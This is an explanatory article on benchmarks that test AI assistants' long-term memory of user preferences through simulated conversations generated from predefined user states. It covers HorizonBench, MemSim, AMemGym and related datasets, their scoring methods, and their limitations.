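# Simulating months of user conversation from a known mental state to evaluate AI assistants

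## Why chat logs do not show what a user wanted

Simulated long-term conversation is a method for testing AI assistants. An evaluator invents a user, decides what that user prefers and what will happen to them over some weeks or months, and has a language model write the conversations the user might have with an assistant. The model under test then reads those conversations and answers questions about what the user wants now. Because the evaluator chose the preferences before any conversation was written, each question has a known right answer. Logs of real conversations are plentiful, but they don't include these answers.

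*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) follows an invented user, Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, a week after a breakup, she asks the assistant to listen rather than lecture, likes an image it offers her, and asks for more stories of that kind. Over the next two months she rebuilds after a fire at the restaurant, wins a national heritage award and announces a run for city council. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the assistant has to decide whether to tell her a story or give her steps to follow.

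The log supports either answer, stories or steps. She asked for stories, and by design the conversations that mention the fire, the award and the campaign do not restate her preferences. But she is now a candidate with a debate in the morning, and plenty of people in that position would want something brisker. Li and colleagues can mark "steps" as correct only because they recorded the change in her preference before generating the December conversation.

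Chen's *latent state* is her preferences, circumstances and beliefs at a given time, which the tested assistant cannot observe directly. A *user simulator* is a program, now usually a prompted language model, that writes the user's side of a conversation. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the simulator's task as producing the next utterance from the distribution P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and Ψ is the information the simulator has about the person. Ψ has no time index in this definition, but a simulation of months needs one because Chen's state changes between September and December. *Ground truth* is the answer against which an evaluator scores a model, here the state that produced the conversation. *Provenance* is the record of which state produced each message and which event caused each change of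 state. Chen's includes an entry showing that the council run changed her preference from storytelling to action plans.

### Working backwards from the text

Reading a preference out of a log is a problem of inference, and Bayes' rule gives its form:

P(states | history) ∝ P(history | states) × P(states)

The left side is the probability of each possible sequence of states, given the log. The first factor on the right is the probability that a user who went through those states would have written these messages. The second is how common that sequence is among users in general. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so multiplying the two factors for every sequence and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probabilities on the left.

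Suppose Chen has one preference, for either stories or plans, with three possible histories. The numbers below are invented for illustration. In the "log", a rough summary of what she wrote, she asks for stories in September, mentions the fire and the campaign, and asks for encouragement in December without naming a style.

| Sequence of preferences | Before reading | Chance of such a log | After reading | After a complaint in December |
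|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories throughout | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Plans from November, because of the campaign | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Plans from October, because of the fire | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

All three sequences produce the same log with the same probability, so the 0.2 cancels and the reader's initial probabilities stay the same. A reader who thinks that political campaigns nearly always change people would start with different probabilities, but the log would not change those either. A longer log does not help if the extra messages are equally likely under all three sequences.

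The last column adds a message that does help distinguish a user who wants plans from one who wants stories. The assistant tells a story, and Chen replies that it should get to the point. Suppose a user who wants plans would reply this way with probability 0.4 and one who wants stories with probability 0.1. The probability that she now wants plans rises from 0.40 to 0.73. But the odds of the campaign over the fire remain three to one, because the complaint is evidence about what she wants, not about when or why she came to want it. An assistant could perhaps manage without knowing when or why, but an evaluator needs that information to tell whether a model overlooked the campaign or noticed it and drew no conclusion. The complaint also exists only because the assistant guessed wrong and the user bothered to object.

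### Adding the answer afterwards

An evaluator with a real log can try to infer the user's mental state later, for instance by paying strangers to read the text and say what the user had in mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works for emotions. The researchers collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. The researchers compared these labels with the writers' own using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an annotator's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that the annotator found. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the models scored 0.40.

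These figures do not transfer directly to chat logs, because they come from posts and concern emotions, not preferences about how an assistant should talk. The task was easier in one way, though, because the writers had marked the emotions they thought their posts *expressed*. Readers missed most of those too.

Strangers also disagree with each other when they judge what a particular user would want. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators who compared two dialogues agreed 47.4% of the time on which system the user would find more satisfying. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.189, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), agreement between human judges fell from 94% on ordinary prompts to 40% on prompts adapted to a specific user, although the second figure comes from a small sample with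 a very wide spread. The researchers attribute the drop to judges having to answer on behalf of someone whose preferences they may not share.

Using language models to interpret chat logs costs less than using strangers, and the models are somewhat better at identifying emotions. They are also more consistent, but agreement among models shows only that they interpret the user similarly, not that they are accurate. *From Feelings to Metrics* reports a pooled comparison, excluding ties, in which models agreed with one another 92% of the time and with people 59% of the time.

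Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested whether model judges could predict users' ratings. In 90-minute interviews, 21 users of AI research tools rated reports and other outputs that a system had tailored to their interests. The model judges never did better at predicting these ratings than always guessing the most common one.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran the closest test on real chats in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took conversations in which a user had complained about a reply, and had a model rewrite the reply twice, once with the complaint and once without it. They kept the cases where only the first rewrite addressed the complaint, and asked a strong model which rewrite was better. It chose the one that addressed the complaint in 34% of cases when a larger model had done the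 rewriting, and in 54% when a smaller one had.

Those percentages are less reliable than they look, because another model call judged whether each rewrite had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a version in which they damaged good replies themselves, for example by swapping one software library for another, so they knew exactly what was wrong. In that version, the same kind of check reached a kappa of 0.81.

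The remaining option is to ask the user, who is surely the best source, though an imperfect one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features, such as length, raised their ratings. Specific requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions, and they often could not tell which method served them better.

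People's choices between responses also vary over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the study tested models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a very small sample, but the finding suggests there may be no stable answer to collect when a preference is mild.

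An interview also records what the user wants at only one moment. To learn what a real Chen wanted in September, October and November, researchers would have to ask her in each of those months, and once she has written on a questionnaire that she prefers action plans, she may well tell the assistant too. Asking her in December what she wanted in September relies on her memory of a preference she may never have put into words.

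### Writing the state first

Don-Yehiya and colleagues could trust their check because they had planted the fault themselves. The simulations likewise set the user's whole state in advance. The generator first draws a sequence of states from P(states), which in practice is a set of rules or prompts that decide, for example, how often a new career changes the kind of encouragement someone likes. It then draws the text from P(history | states) by giving the user simulator each day's state and having it write the messages. It saves both the states and the messages, so nobody has to use Bayes' rule to infer the states from the text.

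Researchers on spoken dialogue systems worked this way long before large language models. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gave each simulated user of a tourist-information service a random hidden goal, such as finding the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. The simulated user kept an "agenda", a stack of things it still meant to say. It took its next utterance from the top of the stack and added new items as the system replied. A system trained entirely on these simulated users found a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues with real people.

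Other researchers often class these simulators as rule-based, which *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) considers a mistake because the agenda method is a probabilistic framework. Work on the method continues, for instance in *ARGUS* (2026).

The same group soon tried the reverse, inferring users' goals and agendas from recorded dialogues, which was much harder. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young had to do this to fit their simulator to the recordings, which don't show either one. They put the number of possible agendas at about 10²⁰, even for users who only wanted to find somewhere to eat, drink or sleep. They made the problem manageable by assuming that an agenda changes only in a few prescribed ways, which reduced the model of those changes to 400 parameters. It is hard to think of a comparable set of rules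 for how the encouragement a person likes changes over six months.

A drawback of starting from the state is that the evaluator chooses both factors in the formula, and neither has to resemble what real people do. Recording the answer also doesn't make the text more informative. If the generator drew the third row of the table and saved "plans, because of the fire", a careful reader who sees only the log would still be right to give that sequence a one in ten chance.

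### What earlier benchmarks recorded

The first benchmarks for preferences and memory over long conversations recorded parts of the user's state but mostly not why it changed. PrefEval (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*) pairs a preference with a later question that a generic answer would get wrong. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks for tips for New Orleans. Each of the 1,000 pairs comes in three forms: the user states the preference outright, reveals it by accepting and rejecting options, or mentions it in passing during a conversation about something else.

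Knowing the preference was already enough to diagnose why the model failed. On one set of restaurant questions, asked ten turns after the user had stated the preference, GPT-4o respected it 7% of the time. With a one-sentence reminder in the prompt to consider the user's preferences, it did so 98% of the time. So the model could find the preference but usually didn't apply it without the reminder.

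PrefEval does not model a person behind the preferences it tests. The text between a preference and the question about it, up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), comes from real chats by unrelated users, so nothing in it could give the user a reason to change. Zhao and colleagues also test preferences that change during the conversation, but Li and colleagues, comparing benchmarks in the HorizonBench paper, find no life events behind PrefEval's preferences.

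LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark by Maharana and colleagues, builds its dialogues on a graph of events in time, so it records what happened to a speaker and when. LongMemEval, published the same year by Wu and colleagues, tests five memory abilities, including whether a model uses the new version of a fact the user has updated. According to Li and colleagues, neither benchmark represents why the tracked information changes. A model can pass such a test by preferring the latest statement on a subject, but that rule fails for Chen, whose latest statement about style is from September.

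PersonaMem, the benchmark Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, came closest. It contains more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 sessions each, in which the user's profile changes over time. Models had to pick the response that suited the profile at that point. The leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, chose correctly about 50% of the time.

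PersonaMem appears to record some causes, since Li and colleagues give it partial credit for changes that follow from events. They have an interest in the comparison, which gives full marks only to HorizonBench, but they also identify a gap that affects how PersonaMem's scores can be interpreted. Its wrong options do not systematically include the user's earlier preference. When a model answers incorrectly about a preference that has changed, the score therefore cannot show whether the model never found the earlier preference or found it and missed the change.

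## How MemSim samples users and facts from a Bayesian network

Facts such as a cousin's age are easier to record than preferences because they are either true or false. *MemSim* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) is an early simulator that uses only such facts: ages, hometowns, phone numbers and meeting times. It tests whether an assistant can read a user's messages and later answer a question about them, such as which cinema seat the user booked for Friday.

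In MemSim, a probability model determines how the facts about a user depend on one another, and the program takes the answers to the test questions directly from those facts. The easiest way to make such a test is to have a language model invent the user, write the messages, and then write the questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to invent the most plausible person each time, so the users lack variety. The models also get many of the answers wrong, especially when a question requires counting across several messages.

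### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives the probability of each of its possible values. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry dating from 1997, uses the example of a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, which affects whether it is slippery. No arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the variables in between.

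The variables with arrows pointing directly at another variable are its *parents*, and the arrows must never form a loop. Once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, the variables further back give no more information about it. The probability of a complete set of values is therefore a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

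MemSim uses a Bayesian network called the Bayesian Relation Network, which has two levels. The upper level consists of entities: the user, relatives, colleagues, work events, entertainment events, places and possessions. The lower level consists of their attributes, such as a colleague's age or an event's location, and the network's arrows run between these attributes. One arrow makes a relative likely to share the user's hometown. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used for their dataset, the seven kinds of entity have 73 attributes in total. Each user has two relatives, two colleagues and two events of each kind, so a full profile contains about 120 values.

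A toy network with four attributes shows how the sampling works. The numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Parent | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| User's education | None | High school 0.6, university 0.4 |
| User's occupation | User's education | Bank teller 0.9 after high school, 0.5 after university; otherwise teacher |
| Colleague's occupation | User's occupation | Same as the user's 0.9; otherwise the other one |
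| Next work event | User's occupation | Banking event 0.8 for a teller, 0.1 for a teacher; otherwise a teaching event |

The program draws each attribute after its parents, a procedure called *ancestral sampling*. It first draws "high school" as the user's education (probability 0.6). Using the occupation probabilities for that education level, it then draws "bank teller" (0.9). Given that occupation, it draws a colleague who is also a teller (0.9) and a banking event (0.8). The probability of the whole profile is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.39.

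The arrows keep the profile coherent. In this network, the user and the colleague have different occupations in 10% of profiles. If the program drew the two occupations independently, each with its correct overall frequency, they would differ in 41%. The network also needs only seven probabilities, whereas a table of all 16 combinations would need 15.

Ancestral sampling also works when MemSim can't calculate the probability of each value it draws. Some attributes, such as the description of a work event, have too many possible values for a table, so the program can prompt a language model with the parents' values and use its reply, which gives a value but not its probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that drawing the attributes in order gives the same distribution of users as drawing whole profiles from the product formula, as long as each draw follows the probabilities set by its parents.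 They can therefore sample from P(states), the first ingredient of a simulation, even though they can't write it down.

Zhang and colleagues had six people rate the profiles' plausibility from 1 to 5. MemSim's profiles averaged 4.91. Profiles that a model wrote from a single prompt averaged 3.02, and profiles whose attributes it generated separately averaged 1.35. GPT-4o also rated the profiles. It gave the separately generated ones 4.32 and rated the single-prompt ones slightly higher than MemSim's, so its ratings alone would have given little reason to use a network.

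MemSim's users were also more varied than the single-prompt profiles. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of each attribute with the Shannon–Wiener index (−Σ p ln p, where p is the share of users with a given value). MemSim averaged 3.05, about the score of an attribute with 21 equally common values. The single-prompt profiles averaged 0.94, which is between the scores for two and three equally common values.

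### Messages and answers from the same facts

MemSim next selects some facts from the profile and turns each into a *hint* made up of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as (uncle Bob, occupation, driver). A language model rewrites each hint as a message from the user. For a simple question, MemSim gives the model the entity and attribute without the value, and the model writes something like "What does my uncle Bob do?" MemSim saves "driver" from the hint as the answer, so no model has to read the message to find it.

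Zhang and colleagues call this *causal generation* because the message and the answer both come from the hint. For harder questions, the program calculates the answer from several hints. For example, it takes four people's education levels from the profile and counts how many studied no further than high school. The assistant under test has to find the same four facts in sentences scattered among others.

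| Question type | What the answer requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | One message | How old is the user's cousin? |
| Multi-hop | Two messages about the same entity, one of which identifies it | Where does the person who left education after high school work? |
| Comparative | The same attribute for two entities | Is the user's boss older than the cousin? |
| Aggregative | The same attribute for more than two entities | How many people studied no further than high school? |
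| Post-processing | Two messages and a further step of reasoning | Which description fits the city where the person born on July 15 works? |

For each question, the program saves the answer in words, a multiple-choice version with wrong options written by a language model, and a list of the messages needed to answer it. When an assistant answers wrongly, an evaluator can use the list to tell whether it failed to find the right messages or found them and reasoned badly.

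MemSim also adds two kinds of distracting messages. Some give the attribute in question for the wrong entity, such as a colleague's age when the question is about a cousin's age. Others give a different attribute of the right entity, such as the cousin's height.

To show what goes wrong when a model writes the answers, Zhang and colleagues gave GLM-4-9B, a small open model, only the messages needed for each question. It correctly answered at least 97% of single-hop and multi-hop questions, 91% of comparative ones and 89% of post-processing ones, but only 38% of aggregative ones. If it had written the answer key, most of the aggregative answers would have been wrong. A stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes in counting four people, so the case against model-written answers is now weaker for questions this simple. But those answers would still need checking, unlike a count taken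 from the profile.

### The MemDaily dataset

Zhang and colleagues used MemSim to generate MemDaily, a Chinese-language dataset of 2,954 message histories with one question each. It covers the five question types, plus a set of multi-hop questions surrounded by irrelevant chatter. The histories contain 26,003 messages, about nine each, and the messages average 16 tokens. One example runs from April 1 to April 9, 2024. MemDaily therefore tests short-term recall of facts and does not simulate months of conversation.

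Human evaluators checked about a fifth of the histories. Given the messages, they judged 99.8% of the written answers correct, along with 99.5% of the multiple-choice answers and 99.8% of the lists of required messages. Because they worked from the messages and not the hidden profile, they were testing whether a reader can recover the recorded answer from the text. MemDaily passes this test because its user states every relevant fact outright, but Mei Ling Chen's log would fail because a reader can't tell from it whether she now wants stories or plans.

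Zhang and colleagues attribute the few errors to the language model's rewriting of the hints. Their worked example contains some possible cases. A job fair is on "the Sunday after next" in the profile but "the next Sunday" in the message, and a colleague's birthday is April 24 in the profile but April 21 in the hint. The published example is an English translation, so the translation may be at fault, but shifting a date by a week can make a recorded answer wrong.

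The evaluators also rated the messages 4.90 out of 5 for naturalness. That seems too high, since one user spends three days telling an assistant a colleague's email address, hobby, phone number and birthday before giving the colleague's name. They rated the messages 3.61 for informativeness, compared with 4.37 for messages from a model that had the full profile and could choose what to mention. Zhang and colleagues expected messages to lose some quality when they had to contain particular facts.

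In the main test, when GLM-4-9B had the whole history, it correctly answered 98% of single-hop questions, 86% of comparative ones and 32% of aggregative ones. Zhang and colleagues then added unrelated social media posts to the histories until only about one message in a hundred came from the user. The single-hop score barely changed, but the comparative score fell to 59%. Giving the model only the messages that a search ranked as most relevant raised the comparative score to 71%.

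The model also answered the questions without seeing any messages. It got 25% of the aggregative questions right, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so even with the full history it did only slightly better than chance. It got 51% of the single-hop questions and 59% of the post-processing questions right, so the wrong options or the wording of the questions must often have given the answer away. Part of the high scores on these two types therefore doesn't come from memory.

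*Learn to Memorize* (2025) later tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the aggregative questions, giving it each history in five blocks. Its accuracy ranged from 29% to 56% depending on how it stored and retrieved the messages. Every score is a multiple of 1/41, so the test set probably had 41 questions, in which case the best method beat the next two by one question. Both models are far weaker than current assistants, so the scores mainly show how well small models performed in 2024 and 2025.

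### What the network leaves out

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations, that MemSim does not cover hidden preferences and that its user sends messages without receiving replies. The design also keeps the facts about the user fixed over time, because the program draws the profile once and never changes it. The dates on the messages show only when the user mentioned a fact.

In MemSim, "causal generation" refers only to how the text and answers are produced, not to why people change. Zhang and colleagues also call the arrows between attributes causal relations, which is truer of some arrows than others. Pearl distinguishes *observing* that a sprinkler is on, which is evidence of a dry season, from *turning it on*, which gives no evidence about the season. To represent turning it on, one deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, sets the sprinkler to "on" and works out the effect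 on the pavement.

If the same operation set the user's hometown to another city, the cousin's hometown would probably change to match, because the network has an arrow from the user's hometown to the cousin's. In reality, neither hometown causes the other, since both depend on where the family lived. This doesn't matter for drawing a believable profile, because the two hometowns match about as often as they should. It would matter in a simulation that changes one part of a user's life and must then determine what else changes.

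*MemBench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended MemSim to preferences and two-way conversation. Its simulated users have broad tastes, such as a favorite film genre, derived from real people's ratings in three public datasets. The user mentions only particular films, books or dishes, and the tested model has to infer the general taste. With conversations of about 10,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 73% of the questions about tastes and 65% of the factual ones. Inferring a taste was no harder for it than recalling a fact, perhaps because each user gives several examples of the same taste.

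MemBench also includes facts that the user later updates, which MemSim lacked. Each update gives the same attribute a new value, and Tan and colleagues describe no event that causes the change. HorizonBench, by contrast, later tied changes in preferences to life events.

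## How AMemGym schedules a user's changes and tests assistants in live conversation

*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a schedule of changes, with life events to explain them. Users in MemSim never change, and those in MemBench change without a reason. *AMemGym* also has the assistant under test talk with the simulated user, whereas earlier benchmarks gave it a finished text to read.

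### From test questions to a schedule

AMemGym's generator works backwards from the test questions. It draws a persona from a pool of 100,000 synthetic profiles, and a language model (GPT-4.1) writes ten questions that this person might ask an assistant at any time over the coming months. For example, one user hosts a monthly bridge evening and asks how to keep it fresh. For each question, the model lists the facts about the user that good advice depends on and gives each fact a few possible values. For the bridge question, the facts are the size of the group and the ages of the guests.

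Several questions may need the same fact under different names, such as "experience level" and "years of work". The model merges these into one list of variables, the *schema*:

Σ = {(s₁, V₁), (s₂, V₂), …, (s_M, V_M)}

Each sⱼ is a variable, such as the guests' ages, and Vⱼ is the set of values it can take. The *state vector* σₜ assigns each variable one value at the end of period t, and the sequence (σ₀, σ₁, …, σ_N) is the user's *trajectory*. Because the questions come before the schema, every variable in the schema affects at least one answer.

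AMemGym's published prompts schedule a user's changes first and then add life events to explain them. The paper's notation suggests the reverse, placing an event eₜ on the arrow from σₜ₋₁ to σₜ as if it caused the change. With the first prompt, the model picks a few variables to change, favoring those that have changed least so far. With the second, it invents events that would explain those changes and leave everything else alone. How often a user changes therefore depends partly on a quota. This matters little in a memory test, but the schedules are not evidence of how a new job or a breakup affects someone's preferences.

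The model then writes the messages that will open each conversation, each of which indirectly reveals a small part of the user's state. In one example, a user who asks how to stay productive without a commute or fixed hours reveals that they work from home on a flexible schedule. To check each message, a model reads it and tries to name the state values it reveals. If the model gets them wrong, the message is rewritten.

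In the last step, the model writes an answer for each combination of values that the user passes through. Each answer is two or three sentences of advice that suit those values without naming them. For a medium-sized bridge group with older guests, the advice is to set up duplicate bridge, a tournament format. If the ages are mixed, the advice is to pair experienced players with younger ones. These answers become the options of a multiple-choice question, which usually has four to seven.

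A classifier C, which is another prompted model, then reads each question and answer and picks the combination of values that the answer fits best. The generator accepts the answer r written for question qᵢ and combination ν only if

C(qᵢ, rᵢ,ν) = ν

and otherwise has it rewritten. The check guards against two options that suit the same state. It does not establish that the advice is good, but the test only needs the right option to identify the state. When two human annotators saw the state and chose an option for 100 questions, they picked the recorded answer 96% and 94% of the time.

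The standard version of AMemGym has 20 users with ten questions each. The assistant answers every question after an initial period and again after each of ten periods of change, for a total of 2,200 answers. The right option can differ each time. Each user has about 47 conversations on average, which total 60,000 to 140,000 tokens depending on how much the assistant writes.

### The normalized memory score

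An assistant's accuracy on these questions depends on more than memory. It can guess correctly, or it can know the user's state and still choose badly. Cheng and colleagues adjust for both:

memory score = (overall − random) / (upper bound − random)

"Random" is the accuracy expected from guessing. The upper bound is the same model's accuracy when the prompt states the user's current values, so it has nothing to remember.

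For GPT-4.1-mini, the published scores imply a random baseline of about 0.23 and an upper bound of about 0.90. With the best memory system, the model answered 43% of the questions correctly, so its memory score was (0.43 − 0.23) / (0.90 − 0.23), or about 0.30. Memory therefore gave it about 30% of the improvement that having the full state would bring. It probably retained more than 30% of the facts, because a typical question depends on two variables. An assistant that retained 55% of the values, independently of one another, would have both values for only about 30% of such questions.

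Every model Cheng and colleagues tested had an upper bound above 0.8, so applying known facts was rarely the main difficulty. But as the conversations accumulated, most models fell below half of their upper bound, and some did no better than guessing in the later periods. Eight models from 2024 and 2025, tested without a memory system, scored from 0.149 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.336 (Claude Sonnet 4). A harder version, with 20 periods, three variables per question and longer conversations, roughly halved the scores of the two models tested on it.

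Repeating the test five times with four of the models changed the scores very little (standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010). But those runs all used the same 20 users, so they don't show how much the scores would change with different users.

### Live and borrowed conversations

An evaluation is *on-policy* if it tests an assistant on conversations the assistant took part in, and *off-policy* if the conversations were written beforehand with another assistant. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do. The earlier notation, P(history | states), leaves out the assistant, but the history depends on the assistant, whose replies it includes. Including the assistant gives P(history | states, assistant), and an off-policy test draws the history using a different assistant from the one being tested.

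*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues for on-policy testing on the general ground that a model's choice to ask a clarifying question or decline a request is visible only in conversations it generates itself.

An older experiment shows that testing models on fixed conversations can rank them misleadingly. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) had people hold 1,446 conversations with four question-answering models. The usual test replayed questions from recorded human conversations and showed the model the human's correct answers as the history, instead of its own. On that test, GraphFlow scored 64.9 and BERT 63.2. In live conversation, 81.0% of GraphFlow's answers were correct, compared with 82.6% of BERT's.

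Putting a model's own answers into the recording doesn't solve the problem, because the next question may depend on the answer the human gave. In one case the model fails to name a band's first song, and the recorded questioner then asks how "it" fared. With the best of the four models, 23% of the recorded questions became invalid this way.

A simulated user can respond to what the assistant has just said. However, *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows that simulators trained on conversations labeled afterwards inherit a bias from the assistant that took part in them. AMemGym's simulator avoids this particular source of bias because it is a prompted model and the generator sets the user's state in advance. Simulating one user with GPT-4.1 costs about $0.17, compared with about $13 to run GPT-4.1 as the assistant under test.

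To find out whether live conversation matters for memory, Cheng and colleagues tested each assistant twice, once on its own conversations and once on conversations the same users had with GPT-4.1. The table gives memory scores for four methods of remembering, all built on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Method | What the assistant keeps | Own conversations | GPT-4.1's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic write, external | Facts that a model extracts, in an outside store that the assistant searches | 0.291 | 0.253 |
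| Retrieval-augmented generation | Raw messages, in an outside store that the assistant searches | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| No memory system | The whole history, in the prompt | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Agentic write, in context | Facts that a model extracts, in the prompt | 0.172 | 0.199 |

The order hardly changes here, but the order of different settings of the first method does, and developers have to make this kind of choice. On its own conversations, the system did best when it retrieved 30 stored facts (0.291, against 0.275 with ten and 0.251 with 50), while on GPT-4.1's conversations it did best with ten. Of the ten configurations, the one that came first in the live test came fourth on GPT-4.1's conversations.

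Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. The second and third configurations in the live test are only 0.003 apart, and what seems to be the top configuration scores 0.296 elsewhere in the paper. The fall from 0.291 to 0.253 is less likely to be noise. Cheng and colleagues suggest that what a memory system stores is closely tied to how its assistant converses, but they used conversations from only one other assistant and did not test which features of those conversations made the difference.

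For models without a memory system, the borrowed conversations were a reasonable substitute. Six of the eight scores changed by 0.015 or less. GPT-4.1's score did not change, as expected, since the borrowed conversations were its own. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose score fell from 0.269 to 0.204, moving it from third place to fifth.

### Write, read and utilization failures

After each period, the assistant also has to report the current value of every variable in the schema. Cheng and colleagues use these reports to sort its wrong answers into three groups. If the assistant correctly reports all the values a question needs but still chooses the wrong option, the error is a *utilization* failure. If it gets a needed value wrong, they check its report from around the time the user disclosed that value. The error is a *write* failure if the value was already wrong then,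 and a *read* failure if it was right then but wrong later.

For the system that keeps extracted facts in the prompt, write failures made up 29% of all answers, read failures 24% and utilization failures 12%. The remaining 35% were correct. The two methods with an outside store had more write and read failures than the model with the whole history in its prompt, but fewer utilization failures, presumably because they gave the model less text to work through.

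These labels describe what the assistant can report, because the test doesn't inspect its memory. If a system stores a fact but can't find it when the first report is due, the error counts as a write failure. This seems to happen, because changing the number of facts the system retrieves mainly changed its rate of write failures.

*EvalMem* (2026) diagnoses errors differently, with a separate check at each stage. One program searches the memory store for the fact, another inspects what the system retrieved, and a third tests whether the model can answer given the right evidence. A wrong answer can receive several labels, because a system may store a fact ambiguously, retrieve it late and then fail to use it. Across seven memory systems on DynaMem-Bench, the live benchmark that accompanies this method, retrieval problems affected an average of 26% of the questions, storage problems 10% and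 answering problems 5%.

An example in the AMemGym paper shows why one label may not be enough to describe a failure. The bridge host's guests used to be mostly over 50 and are now of mixed ages, but the assistant's memory still records the older group. The option about duplicate bridge fits that outdated memory. The assistant picks advice for a group of experienced enthusiasts instead of this option or the correct one. AMemGym's rule would count this as a write or read failure, although the assistant also seems to have ignored what it did remember.

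Fixing one stage can also move errors to the next. Cheng and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions that told the in-context system what to remember, using the test questions, the assistant's answers and the correct answers as feedback. Write failures fell from 29.3% to 26.3%, but utilization failures rose from 11.8% to 13.6%. The memory score rose from 0.172 to 0.197, and by the same amount when the feedback contained only the questions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning what the test would ask. The final instructions included specific items such as "choir logistics".

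### The cost of guaranteed disclosure

It is fair to blame an assistant for forgetting something only if the user mentioned it. AMemGym guarantees this by giving every assistant the same fixed opening messages. Two experts from the research team rated how clearly 200 of these messages conveyed the intended values, and their average rating was 99.1% of the maximum. They saw the intended value beside each message, which made the task easier than inferring the value from the text.

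The experts also checked whether the simulated user contradicted the recorded state later in the conversation. The consistency score was 99.2% across 748 items from 40 conversations. A conversation that never mentions a variable also counts as consistent. Such omissions are likely because the simulator's instructions forbid the user from revealing the value of any schema variable after the opening message, though the user may talk freely about anything else.

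This rule applies even when the assistant asks a question. Asking the bridge host how old the guests are is surely sensible, but the assistant learns nothing by doing so, whereas a real user might supply the missing information. The live conversations therefore test how an assistant's replies affect its memory, but they don't measure how well it finds out what it doesn't know.

DynaMem-Bench is less strict about when the user discloses facts. The simulated user's opening message reveals at least one of the facts the session must disclose, and the user brings up the others as the conversation allows. If any remain near the end, the program makes the user state them in a final message. This happened in 11.6% of sessions, ranging from 4.1% for users with a concise style to 21.4% for those who express themselves indirectly. These simulated users had a list of facts to disclose and up to 18 turns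 to do it. Real users have no such list and tend to disclose less than simulated users.

AMemGym's users always disclose their changes, which also makes changing preferences easier to track. If Mei Ling Chen were an AMemGym user, she would open a conversation in November with a message implying that she now wanted action plans. As with LongMemEval's updated facts, an assistant could then answer correctly in December by keeping the latest value of each variable. Even this is hard for memory systems. On DynaMem-Bench, where users also disclose every change, average accuracy on facts that changed fell from 63.0% before the change to 51.5% after it.

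Which model plays the user makes little difference because the disclosed facts are fixed. Cheng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulator and got nearly the same results. In *EvalMem*, replacing GPT-4o with a small open model changed average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. This is reassuring about the scores, but two simulators given the same facts could produce such similar scores even if neither talks like a real person.

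## How HorizonBench generates six months of conversation from a graph of preferences

HorizonBench's users often mention only the event behind a change in preference, whereas AMemGym's users tell the assistant about every change. For example, an assistant has to infer from Mei Ling Chen's candidacy for city council that she no longer wants stories. The average HorizonBench user has 159 conversations over six simulated months, or nearly one a day.

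### The mental state graph

A language model that writes one conversation at a time has no access to the earlier ones, so the user's character tends to drift. To prevent this, Li and colleagues include information from a *mental state graph* in every call to the model. The graph stores the user's persona, social ties, past events and preferences, and the tested assistants have no access to it.

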